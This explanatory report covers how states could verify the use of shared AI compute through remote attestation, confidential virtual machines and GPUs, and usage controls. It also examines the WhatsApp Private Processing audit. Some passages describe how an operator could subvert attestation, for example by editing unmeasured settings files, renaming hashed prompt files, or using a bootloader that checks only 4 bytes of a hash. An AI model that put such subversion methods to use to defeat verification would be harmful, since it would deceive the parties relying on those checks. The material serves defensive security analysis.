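# Attestation and verifiable usage controls for governing shared AI compute

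## Computing power used by several states, and how it is governed now

Shared compute is computing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI) that people use without owning or operating it, or that several parties own together. It consists mainly of accelerators, which are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Data centres hold thousands of them, and the arrangements for owning and using them often cross borders. A ministry in one country may rent accelerators that are located in a second country, owned by a company from a third, and designed in a fourth.

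All of these parties have reasons to care what the machines are doing, but most of them cannot check. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed two kinds of remedy. With attestation, a chip sends a signed report of the software loaded on it, and a remote party can check that report. A verifiable usage control is a technical limit on what the machines may do, who may use them, how much or where, and outsiders can confirm that the limit is in force. Both are meant to let states share computing power without having to trust one another's claims about how it is used.

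### Why most states cannot build it all at home

AI computing power is unevenly spread. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. Ownership is even more concentrated. By another Epoch AI count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Many countries have no large public facility. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a 2025 count by Oxford researchers, who found cloud data centres with AI accelerators in only 33 countries, 24 of which had equipment for training models.

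Besides money, a country that wants its own AI computing power needs land, water and hardware that few companies can supply. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that a single AI training facility needs 200 acres or more, and that the largest sites need up to 5 million gallons of water a day. The hardware depends on a few companies: Nvidia in the United States dominates GPU design, the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures over 90% of advanced GPUs. The Forum concludes that only the United States and China come close to owning the whole supply chain. World capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so a country would have to more than triple its stock every year just to keep its present share.

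The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) likewise finds that most countries cannot fund or sustain all the computing they need, especially for training the most advanced models. Both the Institute and the Forum advocate a particular form of sharing, so neither is a neutral source, but the ownership figures also support this finding.

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, makes a positive argument for sharing computing power. Training a model has a large fixed cost, while the cost of running it rises with use. Countries could therefore split the cost of training and then each run the model on their own machines. This works only if the partners can trust a shared facility during training.

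### The main forms of sharing

The most common form of shared compute is the commercial cloud, where a provider owns and runs the machines and customers rent them by the hour or by contract. The industry calls this infrastructure as a service. Governments use it heavily. The World Economic Forum gives the example of Singapore, which has moved more than 70% of its eligible government systems onto commercial clouds.

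A state that builds a data centre at home may still be part of this market, because a foreign company may run the building. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public records on 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the investment, and 56% among projects that reported AI uses. The estimate is rough because it uses investment as a proxy for computing power, and because the team could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total.

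The operator's nationality matters because international law lets a state claim authority over its own citizens and companies when they act abroad (the nationality principle), as well as over what happens in its territory (the territorial principle). Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data held in other countries. Richardson and colleagues add that actual control also depends on the state's power to enforce its legal claim and on whether the company cooperates.

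A second form is the pooled public supercomputer. The European Union and participating states buy these machines together through the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). Under its founding regulation, the Union pays up to half the purchase and running costs of the largest machines and receives the same share of machine time. The host country, or the group of countries behind the bid, gets the rest. For mid-range machines, the Union's maximum share is 35%. A local "hosting entity", typically a national computing centre, operates each machine. Use must focus on civilian applications, though the Union can demand direct access in emergencies or for its own security and defence.

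In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) created a legal basis for "AI gigafactories", jointly owned facilities that bring in private capital and are large enough to develop and run very large models. The Union may pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, one or more states must contribute at least as much, and a consortium covers the rest and the running costs. A gigafactory may have sites in several member states. If an access agreement with an entity from outside the Union might raise security concerns, public representatives must approve it in advance.

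The last arrangement is the digital embassy, in which a state keeps data or runs workloads abroad under its own law and control. The Tony Blair Institute distinguishes this from simply renting foreign machines by its legal protection and the host's political commitment. Digital embassies were first meant only as backups.

### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

Estonia runs much of its government online, and large cyberattacks in 2007 showed how vulnerable this made it. On 20 June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of essential state records in a data centre belonging to the Luxembourg government. These records include the land, population and business registers, according to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public-sector innovation. Patrick Houtsch, director of Luxembourg's government IT centre, told Euronews (2019) that Estonia could have used a public cloud,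 but would not have had the same guarantees about the protection and location of its information.

Those guarantees are legal ones, set out in a treaty whose full text appears in the *Projet de loi* (2017) of Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies. Under Article 3, no Luxembourg official may enter the premises without Estonia's approval, which the parties presume in a fire or similar emergency. Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process (Article 5), and its data count as state archives, exempt from search and seizure (Article 6). Disputes go to three arbitrators. Either side may end the agreement with 24 months' notice, and Luxembourg must then hand over the equipment and data only to Estonia's representative. Luxembourg's government told parliament that the site is not an embassy in international law. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it, so the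 two states wrote similar protections into the new treaty.

The agreement is about as strong a promise of non-interference as one state can give another, but it includes very little about checking how the premises are used. Article 7 forbids any use incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with international law, yet Luxembourg has no right to inspect, and Article 3 keeps its officials out. This hardly matters for a backup of the land register, because the contents are harmless to the host, and Estonia can encrypt them before they leave the country. It matters more for AI work, because a host may care a great deal what a foreign government trains on its soil. An ordinary processor also has to decrypt data to compute on them, which gives whoever runs the machine an opportunity to read them.

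Governments are still moving in that direction. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. Bahrain has passed a law that lets foreign law govern designated cloud environments on its territory, and Saudi Arabia has drafted one, the Global AI Hub Law. The Saudi draft would allow whole data centres to operate under a guest country's law. According to the World Economic Forum, it would also allow shared environments in which foreign workloads run under their home state's authority.

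### A data centre in state H

In a hypothetical case, a data centre in state H, the host state, has 10,000 accelerators. A company under H's law, the operator, physically runs it. States A and B, the tenants, have each hired part of the capacity and send their own work there. A company in state S, the supplier state, designed the chips, and S has legal power over that company. The verifier is whoever checks a claim about how the machines are used, whether an official in A or an inspector whom all sides accept.

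A facility with 10,000 accelerators is mid-sized by current standards. Germany's public supercomputer Jupiter has 24,000 GPUs. If the 10,000 accelerators were Nvidia H100s, a widely used model from 2022, they would make up about 1/1,700 of the world total that Stanford HAI reports.

Suppose A wants to train a model on its citizens' medical records. It wants secrecy, so that the operator, H and B cannot see the records or the finished model. It wants correct execution, meaning that the machines run the program it sent and not an altered one or one that uses less compute. It also wants uninterrupted service, because a training run is worth little if it stops when relations with H worsen. B is also a tenant and wants the same protections.

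S, by contrast, wants its conditions on the chips' use to hold after delivery. It let the chips leave the country, perhaps under export controls, on the understanding that nobody would use them for certain purposes, such as designing weapons. A and B may also have agreed that neither will train a model above a certain size, or that each will keep to half the machines, and each wants to know that the other is complying.

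Several of these wishes conflict. A's secrecy prevents B and S from seeing whether A has kept its promises, and a power to halt prohibited work could also halt A's legitimate work. An arrangement that satisfied only one party would be easy to design, such as complete secrecy for A or full monitoring for S.

### What the parties rely on today

States that share computing power now rely on contracts, treaties and the company that runs the machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the role that company could play. It compares cloud providers to banks and airlines, which governments already require to identify customers, keep records and refuse service in specified cases. A provider could help a regulator by securing the systems it houses, recording how much computing power each customer uses, verifying what customers report, and cutting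 off those who break the rules. Customer identity checks came closest to being put into practice. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 called for providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or only running one, and how much computing the job used, from billing records and basic technical data that it mostly collects already. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider cannot tell which data went into the training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues also list evasion as an unsolved problem, because a customer who knows how the provider classifies workloads can try to disguise one.

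This may be good enough domestically, where the regulator can fine the provider, search its offices and question its staff. In the example, A and S have no such powers in H. Suppose A suspects that B has exceeded its half of the machines and asks the operator, which sends a spreadsheet showing that B used 4,800 accelerators in March. A has nothing to compare the spreadsheet with, so it cannot tell whether the operator made a mistake or altered the figure under pressure from H's government. Identity checks do not help either, because everybody already knows who B is.

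European pooling has the same structure but is backed by better courts. Each EuroHPC hosting entity must set up a certified audit procedure covering users' access time, and must send the governing board an audit report and usage data by 31 January each year. The rules for gigafactories also require a yearly report. The information therefore comes from the party that runs the machine. That is a reasonable basis for dividing machine time among EU members, who accept the jurisdiction of a common Court of Justice and share many other interests, but it would be a weak one between states that suspect each other of secretly training military systems.

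### Proving use and restricting use

Evidence of how the machines are used could fill the gap, and so could a limit on how they can be used. In a lorry, a tachograph provides evidence by recording how fast the driver went. It can't stop the driver from speeding, though fear of the record may make the driver careful. A speed limiter stops the lorry from going above a set speed, but it doesn't show the police whether somebody has disconnected it.

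The same holds in the data centre. A signed report that B's machines ran a certain program would be evidence, but it would not stop B from running another program tomorrow. A chip that cannot work in groups of more than 1,000 would be a restriction, but if only the operator could see whether the setting was active, A would still have to take the operator's word. A verifiable usage control combines a restriction with evidence that it is in force. Which part a party needs more depends on its aim. Evidence that its own program ran unaltered is very useful to A, while limits are more useful to S, which fears misuse it could not undo.

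Evidence of this kind rests on three pieces of standard cryptography.

A hash function takes data of any length and returns a short number of fixed length, called a hash, which is always the same for the same data. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" is 64 characters long and begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one letter in a million-line program would change its hash just as thoroughly, and nobody has published a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. A can therefore publish the hash of its training program, and anyone with a copy can check whether it is identical. The hash does not show what the program does or whether it is any good.

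A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret number, the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check signatures but not make them. Here is a toy example using RSA, a common signature scheme, in which the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign a message whose hash is 4, the owner computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, anyone can compute 16³ = 4,096, divide by 33 and confirm that the remainder is 4, the same as the hash. A forger could work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, so real RSA keys use numbers over 600 digits long, which nobody can factor by known methods on today's computers. Many chips use elliptic curves instead, to the same effect. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true.

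A certificate chain lets A check whose key signed a report. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given owner. Suppose an accelerator in H sends A a signed report and a public key that A has never seen. The chip also sends a certificate for that key, signed with the key that the designer in S uses for that product line, and a second certificate for the product-line key, signed with the designer's root key. A checks the signatures in turn, and if all are valid, it needs to know only the root key in advance to recognise any of the 10,000 chips. Web browsers check the identity of a bank's website similarly. A must get the root key by a route it trusts, and it must trust the designer, a company under the law of S, to issue certificates only to genuine chips.

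## How a machine proves what software it is running

Remote attestation gives A evidence from the chip, whereas A had to take the operator's spreadsheet on trust. The machine measures the software it loads, and the chip signs the result with a key that the operator cannot read. A can then check what a machine in H has loaded without relying on anyone who works in the building.

A measurement here is a hash of software and settings. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a reference document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, divides the work among three roles. An attester produces the evidence, a verifier checks it, and a relying party decides what to do with the result. In the example, the server in H is the attester, and A is both verifier and relying party, though A could leave the checking to someone it trusts.

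### State A's workload, step by step

Attestation starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns a different secret key into fuses in each chip. The chip's design keeps ordinary software from reading this key. The designer also issues a certificate for the matching public key. The secret key and the chip's fixed start-up code form the root of trust, on which all the chip's later attestations depend.

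A then packs an operating system, drivers, the training program and its settings into one image, and computes the hash that a machine should report after loading it. A encrypts the medical records and sends them to the operator with the image, but keeps the decryption key on its own server.

The operator now starts the machine. Computers start in stages: permanent code loads the firmware, the firmware loads a small program called a bootloader, the bootloader loads the core of the operating system (the kernel), and the kernel runs applications. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control. The chip keeps the running result in a register that software cannot overwrite. Software can only extend it, by this rule:

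new value = hash(old value, hash of the next stage)

In a toy version, each stage has a number instead of a hash, and the machine updates the register by multiplying the old value by 10, adding the new stage's number and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97. If the bootloader is 4, the kernel 7 and A's training program 5, the register goes from 0 to 4, then 47, then 87. If the operator substitutes an altered program with the number 6, the register ends at 88. Loading the right parts in the wrong order (7, 4, 5) gives 66. It is easy to find an extra stage that brings the toy register back to 87, but nobody knows how to do that with a real hash function such as SHA-256.

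This is secure because each stage hashes the next one before running it. An altered program cannot keep its hash from being recorded, because the kernel hashes it before it runs. An altered kernel could report a false hash for the program, but by then the bootloader has already put the kernel's own hash into the register. The same reasoning applies to each earlier stage, back to the permanent code, which nobody can alter and which A has to trust.

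Once the machine is running, A sends it a nonce, a random number that A has never used before. The chip puts the nonce into a report along with the register's value and the versions of its firmware. Software can add a short piece of data to the report, and A's software adds the hash of a public key that it has just created inside the machine. The chip then signs the whole report.

A checks the signature and follows the certificate chain up to the designer's root key. It confirms that the designer has not revoked any of the certificates, that the nonce is the one A sent, and that the measurement equals the hash A computed on its own machines. If every check passes, A's server encrypts the decryption key with the public key from the report and releases it. The software in H can then decrypt the records and begin training.

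Birkholz and colleagues describe the same release of keys for health data and for secret AI models. A company could therefore also use it to run a valuable model on somebody else's hardware, and NVIDIA has published a design for that purpose. The check must finish before the system accepts any data. Otherwise, Gloria Z (2026) warns in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, secrets sit for a time on a machine that nobody outside has verified.

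### What happens if the operator cheats

Suppose officials in H press the operator to add a few lines of code to the training program to copy out the medical records. The chip measures the altered program and signs a report of the measurement. The signature and certificate chain are valid, but the measurement differs from the one A expects, so A withholds the key and the operator cannot decrypt the records.

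The operator might instead save a good report to reuse later. On 1 March it runs A's real software, receives the nonce 58213 and stores the chip's signed report. In April it loads the altered program, and A sends the nonce 90417. The stored report contains 58213, and changing it to 90417 would invalidate the signature. Each of the other obvious tricks also fails at a particular step.

| What the operator does | Where it fails |
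|---|---|
| Loads altered software | The measurement differs from A's expected value |
| Replays an old report | The nonce is wrong |
| Edits the measurement in a report | The signature is invalid |
| Signs an invented report with its own key | The certificate chain does not lead to the designer |
| Forwards a genuine report from another machine | Only the machine that made the report can open the key A sends |
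| Runs firmware with a known flaw | The version or measurement is not on A's list of acceptable ones |

The operator can also refuse to run the software or to answer A's request. A then knows that something is wrong and can withhold its key, which keeps its data secret. But A is left without computing power, because attestation cannot make anyone in H keep the machine on.

Another weakness is that the machine may have taken the measurements long before the chip signed the report, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. The nonce shows only that the chip signed the report after A chose the number, and the measurements may date from when the machine started. A can ask for a new report every hour and still miss an intruder who exploited a bug in the running program, because the start-up measurements would not change.

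A measurement can also leave out something important. Gloria Z cites a review of WhatsApp's private AI system in which the security firm Trail of Bits treated incomplete measurement as a major source of vulnerabilities. Programs often read settings when they start. If A's program reads the address where it sends its results from a file that the hash does not cover, the operator can change the address and the report will still match. One remedy is to include the settings file's hash in the measured start-up command. Even a complete measurement only identifies the program and does not show whether it obeys any agreed rule.

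### Audit certificates, signed logs and encryption

Attestation covers far less than an audit, but it applies to one machine at close to the present moment, and A can repeat it whenever it likes. An audit certificate is a statement by a person or firm that examined the data centre on certain days. An auditor can look into matters that no chip measures, such as who holds the keys to the server room or how the operator screens its staff, but A cannot learn from an audit in January what a particular server loaded this morning.

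If the operator signs a log showing that B used 4,800 accelerators and later claims it was 5,200, A can prove that the operator changed its figure. But the operator could have logged a false figure in the first place. An attestation report is harder to falsify because the operator has the machine but not the signing key. That advantage disappears if someone extracts the key from the chip or persuades the designer to certify a fake key.

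Encryption keeps data from people without the key, but unlike attestation, it doesn't identify the software that receives the key. Without attestation, A could encrypt its records flawlessly and still hand the key to an altered program. Attestation alone isn't enough either, because an administrator could copy the records out of the machine's memory even while A confirmed that the right program was running. The protocol above works only if the operator cannot read the data once they are in the machine.

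### Protecting memory from the machine's owner

Cloud servers normally run a program called a hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into several virtual machines. Each customer's virtual machine looks like a separate computer, but the hypervisor manages the memory of all of them and can read it. Anyone who controls the hypervisor, which in H means the operator, can therefore read that memory too.

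A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes that access. Early versions such as Intel's SGX protected a single application, had little memory and required programmers to write special software. The two main current systems for server processors are Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). Both protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, so A can run ordinary programs inside. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine.

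Each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary encryption key, which the processor keeps in hardware that no software can read. A circuit on the processor encrypts data on their way to the memory chips and decrypts them when they return. The hypervisor still decides how much memory and processor time A gets, but if it reads A's memory, it sees only encrypted data. The processor also blocks attempts to alter that memory or move its contents. AMD's earlier version of SEV gave weaker protection against such changes, and *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends SEV-SNP for this reason.

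The protection stops at the edge of the processor, so A has to encrypt whatever it writes to disk or sends over the network. The operator can see when the virtual machine uses memory and how much traffic it sends, but cannot read the contents. Intel and AMD have had to fix a series of security flaws in their systems, and neither company promises that its system will withstand an expert who takes the hardware apart.

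### Extending the boundary to the GPU

A GPU is a separate chip with its own memory, so TDX or SEV-SNP alone would protect A's records only until training began. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100. This mode works only with a processor that has TDX or SEV, so A needs protection on both chips.

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of the design. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the rest from patents, the open parts of the driver, and intercepted messages between the software and an H100. When the GPU starts in confidential mode, it sets up a protected region in its memory and a firewall that blocks outside access. The team tested the firewall by reading every position in the 16-megabyte window through which a host computer normally accesses the GPU's controls. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of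 the positions returned a value other than zero or an error code. In confidential mode, only 0.02% (1,042 positions) did. NVIDIA doesn't document these positions, so the team could not tell whether all of them were harmless.

The GPU has its own fused identity key and produces its own report. It derives the key that signs the report by combining the fused secret with measurements of its firmware. Software inside A's confidential virtual machine collects five certificates, which lead from the signing key up to NVIDIA's root. It discards the root certificate that the driver supplied and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then checks with an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. The report has 64 slots for measurements, and the software compares these measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes in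 signed files. If everything matches, A can switch the GPU into its ready state. The GPU accepts A's programs only after this switch.

A should insist on both reports, because a genuine GPU doesn't protect A if the virtual machine sending it data is compromised. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) describes a service that checks the processor's and the GPU's evidence together before the customer releases any keys. A could instead check the processor's report itself and let its measured start-up program check the GPUs. Either way, the check that Gu and colleagues describe uses online services run by a company subject to S's law.

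To send the records to the GPU, the driver encrypts them and places them in a shared area called a bounce buffer, because other devices cannot read the confidential virtual machine's private memory. The GPU copies the encrypted records from the buffer and decrypts them inside its protected region. The encryption method, AES-GCM, attaches a tag to each message that reveals any alteration, and a counter lets the GPU reject messages that someone has recorded and resent. The data are unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, where only the firewall blocks outside access.

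This link protects the contents of messages better than it conceals activity. Gu and colleagues found that commands to one of the GPU's control processors travelled with most of their labels unencrypted. An attacker who controls the host can follow the sequence of commands, and might reorder, repeat or drop some by changing the markers that show which command comes next. The time a transfer takes can also reveal its size. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the labels too.

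### From one GPU to eight

A single H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for the largest models, so servers usually hold eight GPUs. The GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection, and chips called NVSwitches route the traffic.

NVIDIA has offered confidential computing across several GPUs in two forms, though some descriptions give the impression that it cannot cover such a group. Gu and colleagues tested only one GPU because their server did not support a multi-GPU configuration at the time. In June 2026, Gloria Z still listed as one difficulty that frontier models are too large for a single TEE.

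On Hopper, the mode is called Protected PCIe. The operator assigns all eight GPUs and all four switches in a server to one confidential virtual machine. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, traffic between the processor and the GPUs is encrypted, but traffic over NVLink is not. The NVLink traffic is protected because one tenant has the whole group of GPUs and switches, so no other tenant is connected to it. NVIDIA has made this mode generally available, and its attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

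Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware. The operator can divide a server into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs, so A and B could each have four in the same machine. Software support came after the chips did. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. The user was told that support would come in an upcoming release, and a later message confirmed that eight-GPU systems with B200 chips were working.

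Published tests followed in 2026. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran confidential virtual machines on a server with eight B300s, a later Blackwell model. In a two-GPU group, data moved between the GPUs at 510 gigabytes per second, and when two tenants used the server at the same time, each saw only their own pair. A four-GPU group started correctly, but the team ran no calculations on it, and a software bug prevented a full test with eight. A month later, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) reported training runs and live models on eight B200s in confidential mode.

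Each of those B200s had 183 gigabytes of usable memory, or 1,464 gigabytes for eight. At one byte per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model), eight GPUs could hold more than a trillion parameters, minus the space needed for working memory. Gloria Z's objection therefore holds for a single GPU, and perhaps for some of the largest models, but Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 397 billion parameters.

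### How much speed it costs

Three companies published measurements of confidential mode on Blackwell in 2026. Each used Intel processors with TDX and compared the same hardware with the protection on and off. The measurements come from Asad and Grunseid at Confidential.ai, Yin and Wang at Phala, and NVIDIA, which tested its own product. All three companies have a commercial interest in good results, although Yin and Wang's headline figures are unfavorable.

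| Source | Hardware | Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | Running MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), tuned software | 1.5% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | The same | About 3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Running Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters | Steps 11–13% longer, or 24% with the 8-bit number format FP8 |
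| Yin and Wang | B300 | Running models of 26 to 35 billion parameters, default settings | 13–28% less output |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Running Qwen3.5-397B, tuned software | 1.0–7.5% less output |

The results vary so much because confidential mode slows the movement of data and instructions into and between GPUs, which some programs do far more often than others. It hardly affects the arithmetic. Yin and Wang found that a B300 in this mode multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed.

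Asad and Grunseid found that a single instruction from the processor to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. One model they ran needed roughly 185 such instructions for every step of its output, which should add about 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured time per step rose by about that much, from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Programmers can avoid most of this delay by recording a long series of instructions once and letting the GPU replay it. With that technique and some software patches, Asad and Grunseid cut the performance loss on one GPU to about 1% in most tests of a 72-billion-parameter model, with a worst case of 6.5%.

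Another large loss comes from software that copies data while the GPU is computing. This is meant to save time, but in confidential mode the copies have to wait for one another. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost output on one model by turning this feature off with a single setting. A redesigned loader also cut the load time of a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4. Most of their B300 figures come from single runs on hardware they had to give back, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The larger effects are more convincing because the team found the same bottleneck on other NVIDIA GPUs.

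Encrypting NVLink reduced the speed of transfers between B200s by 10–18%, and better software cannot remove this slowdown. It has little effect on a chatbot that writes long answers, because the GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the question. In one series of tests on eight GPUs, the performance loss fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens (word fragments) to 1.1% for answers of 2,048. Training slows down more because the GPUs have to exchange results at every step.

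NVIDIA's headline figure for this is "98%" of normal performance, but only two of the 14 combinations of load and text length in its own table reached that level. The average loss was 3.9%, which is still small. A, which wants to train a model, should plan on a slowdown closer to Asad and Grunseid's training result, where each step took 13% longer. At that rate, a 30-day run on one server would take about 34 days. That delay seems acceptable for keeping medical records secret, provided that A's engineers tune the software.

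These figures exclude the time attestation takes. According to NVIDIA, attestation normally happens once at start-up and adds no delay to individual requests.

### The switches, and the other servers

When several tenants share a Blackwell server, a program called Fabric Manager assigns GPUs to each tenant and sets how the switches route data between the GPUs. It runs on the operator's side, outside every tenant's confidential virtual machine.

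Yin and Wang listed what a tenant could check on their B300 server in May 2026. The tenant could verify the processor's report, the GPUs' reports and whether each GPU was in confidential mode. It could also see whether the connections appeared healthy and which GPUs it could reach. But nothing in the evidence identified the Fabric Manager program, its settings or the routing tables it had loaded into the switches. If the operator ran a modified Fabric Manager, the tenant's checks could all still succeed.

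Yin and Wang describe this as missing evidence and do not report an attack. Since Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, data sent to the wrong place should still be unreadable there. Even so, A has to trust the operator about part of the machine, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary. A could avoid sharing switches by renting whole servers, but Fabric Manager would still be the operator's program. Yin and Wang suggest having Fabric Manager sign the routing tables and moving it into its own confidential virtual machine, which could then produce reports like any other.

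A's half of the data centre is 5,000 accelerators, or 625 servers with eight GPUs each. A would have to check 625 processor reports and 5,000 GPU reports, which a program can do easily. Training one model across all those servers is harder, because the GPUs must also exchange data over the data centre's network. Normally a network card can read a GPU's memory directly. Asad and Grunseid note that confidential mode blocks this, so the data have to go through the processor and its bounce buffers at both ends. They did not measure the slowdown, and neither Yin and Wang nor NVIDIA tested more than one server. The 11–13% figure for training may therefore be much too low for a run on thousands of GPUs.

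Newer hardware may help. If the processor and the device both support a standard called TDISP, a confidential virtual machine could admit a GPU or network card as a trusted device and do without the bounce buffers. NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, also enlarges the protected group. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors as a single protected domain. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would begin selling the platform in the second half of 2026. With such racks, A's 5,000 accelerators would form about 70 groups instead of 625, but the groups would still have to communicate over the operator's network.

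## From identified software to permitted use

State A can learn what it needs from a valid attestation report because A wrote the program and knows what it does. But suppose S let the accelerators go to H on condition that B uses its share only to run one approved model, behind a filter that refuses requests for help with weapons. B's machine sends S a report with a valid signature and a measurement. S now knows which program the machine loaded, but S did not write it and cannot tell from the hash whether it contains the filter.

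To conclude that B is complying, S needs a measurement that covers every setting that can change the program's behaviour. It also needs source code that somebody competent has read, and a way to confirm that this code produces the program with that hash. The condition must also be exact enough for a program to check. A published audit shows what can go wrong when any of these is missing.

### Failures in WhatsApp's private AI service

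WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them, which also prevents Meta's servers from summarising them. Meta therefore built Private Processing, which runs AI models on users' messages inside confidential virtual machines, using AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Before the launch, Meta gave six consultants from Trail of Bits full access to the source code. Their report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), lists 28 problems, eight of high severity. They found no sign that Meta could see users' data during processing. They mainly examined what a malicious Meta engineer could do, and such an engineer has much the same powers as the operator in H.

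Incomplete measurement caused two of the most serious problems. The virtual machine read a settings file from the host computer after the chip had taken its measurement. An engineer could add a line to the file that made the system load extra code, and that code could copy every message to another server without changing the measurement. The measurement also left out the tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. The auditors added a fake device to these tables and used it to write a value of their choice into the virtual machine's memory. Meta now rejects dangerous settings, and its start-up program checks the tables.

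A hash can also cover the contents of every file but not how the system uses them. Meta hashed its model files and prompts in alphabetical order of their names, but left out the names themselves. Suppose a file named "long" holds the instructions for summarising long conversations, and one named "short" holds those for short conversations. If an engineer renames "long" to "ignored" and "short" to "long", the contents stay in the same order, so the hash does not change, but the service now applies the wrong instructions to long conversations. Meta did not change this, arguing that these files cannot run code. That argument would not satisfy S if one of the files held the filter's instructions.

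Even complete measurement doesn't help if nobody has read the program. At the time of the audit, Meta's software switched on the GPU's confidential mode but never requested the GPU's attestation report, so a fake device could have posed as the GPU and recorded the messages. Every genuine copy of the software had this flaw and still matched the expected hash. Meta added the attestation check after the auditors reported the flaw.

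Reviewers read source code, but a machine runs a binary, the file of machine instructions that build tools produce from it. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source and tools gets an identical binary. A reviewer can then build the program, hash it and compare the result with the attested measurement. Meta could not offer reproducible builds, and its staff compiled one start-up program, the bootloader, by hand. Hess and colleagues describe how an engineer could substitute a version that compares only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. Finding a malicious file that matches 4 bytes takes about 4 billion attempts, which is easy for a computer, while matching all 32 would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts. The altered bootloader would behave normally in tests, and Meta would publish the altered version's hash as the approved one.

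Meta has since automated its builds and now records which source each one came from. Full reproducibility was still a challenge, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Gloria Z describes a common substitute, in which a build service signs a statement of the source it used. This is easier to arrange but requires S to trust the build service.

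The last failure was in the rule that WhatsApp should accept only software that appeared in a public log. Meta had several logs, including test logs that nobody monitored, and the app did not check which one an entry came from. An engineer could have registered malicious software in a test log, and users' phones would have accepted it. In another test, the auditors altered a file so that it no longer matched its logged hash. The checking program reported an error, but the main service started anyway. Meta fixed both problems.

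Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems and partly resolved four. The other eight were minor. Trail of Bits concludes that the faults lay in the implementation, not in the idea of a TEE. This is encouraging, but the auditors needed 12 engineer-weeks and Meta's full cooperation to find the faults. B would have to give similar access to someone S trusts.

### How outsiders check the services now in use

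Gloria Z finds that the private AI services run by Apple, Google and Meta follow a common pattern. The user's device checks the server's attestation before sending anything, then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE. For this check to be useful, outsiders also need a log of the approved software, a way to audit the code, or both.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes how the company logs its software releases. When Meta releases new software, it sends the hash to Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company, which adds it to the log with a date and a signature. WhatsApp will not connect to a machine whose measurement has no valid entry. Meta also promises to give eligible researchers the corresponding binaries. It could still deploy malicious software, but doing so would leave a public record, and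 it could not secretly give one user a special version. Entries also expire, and Meta publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours.

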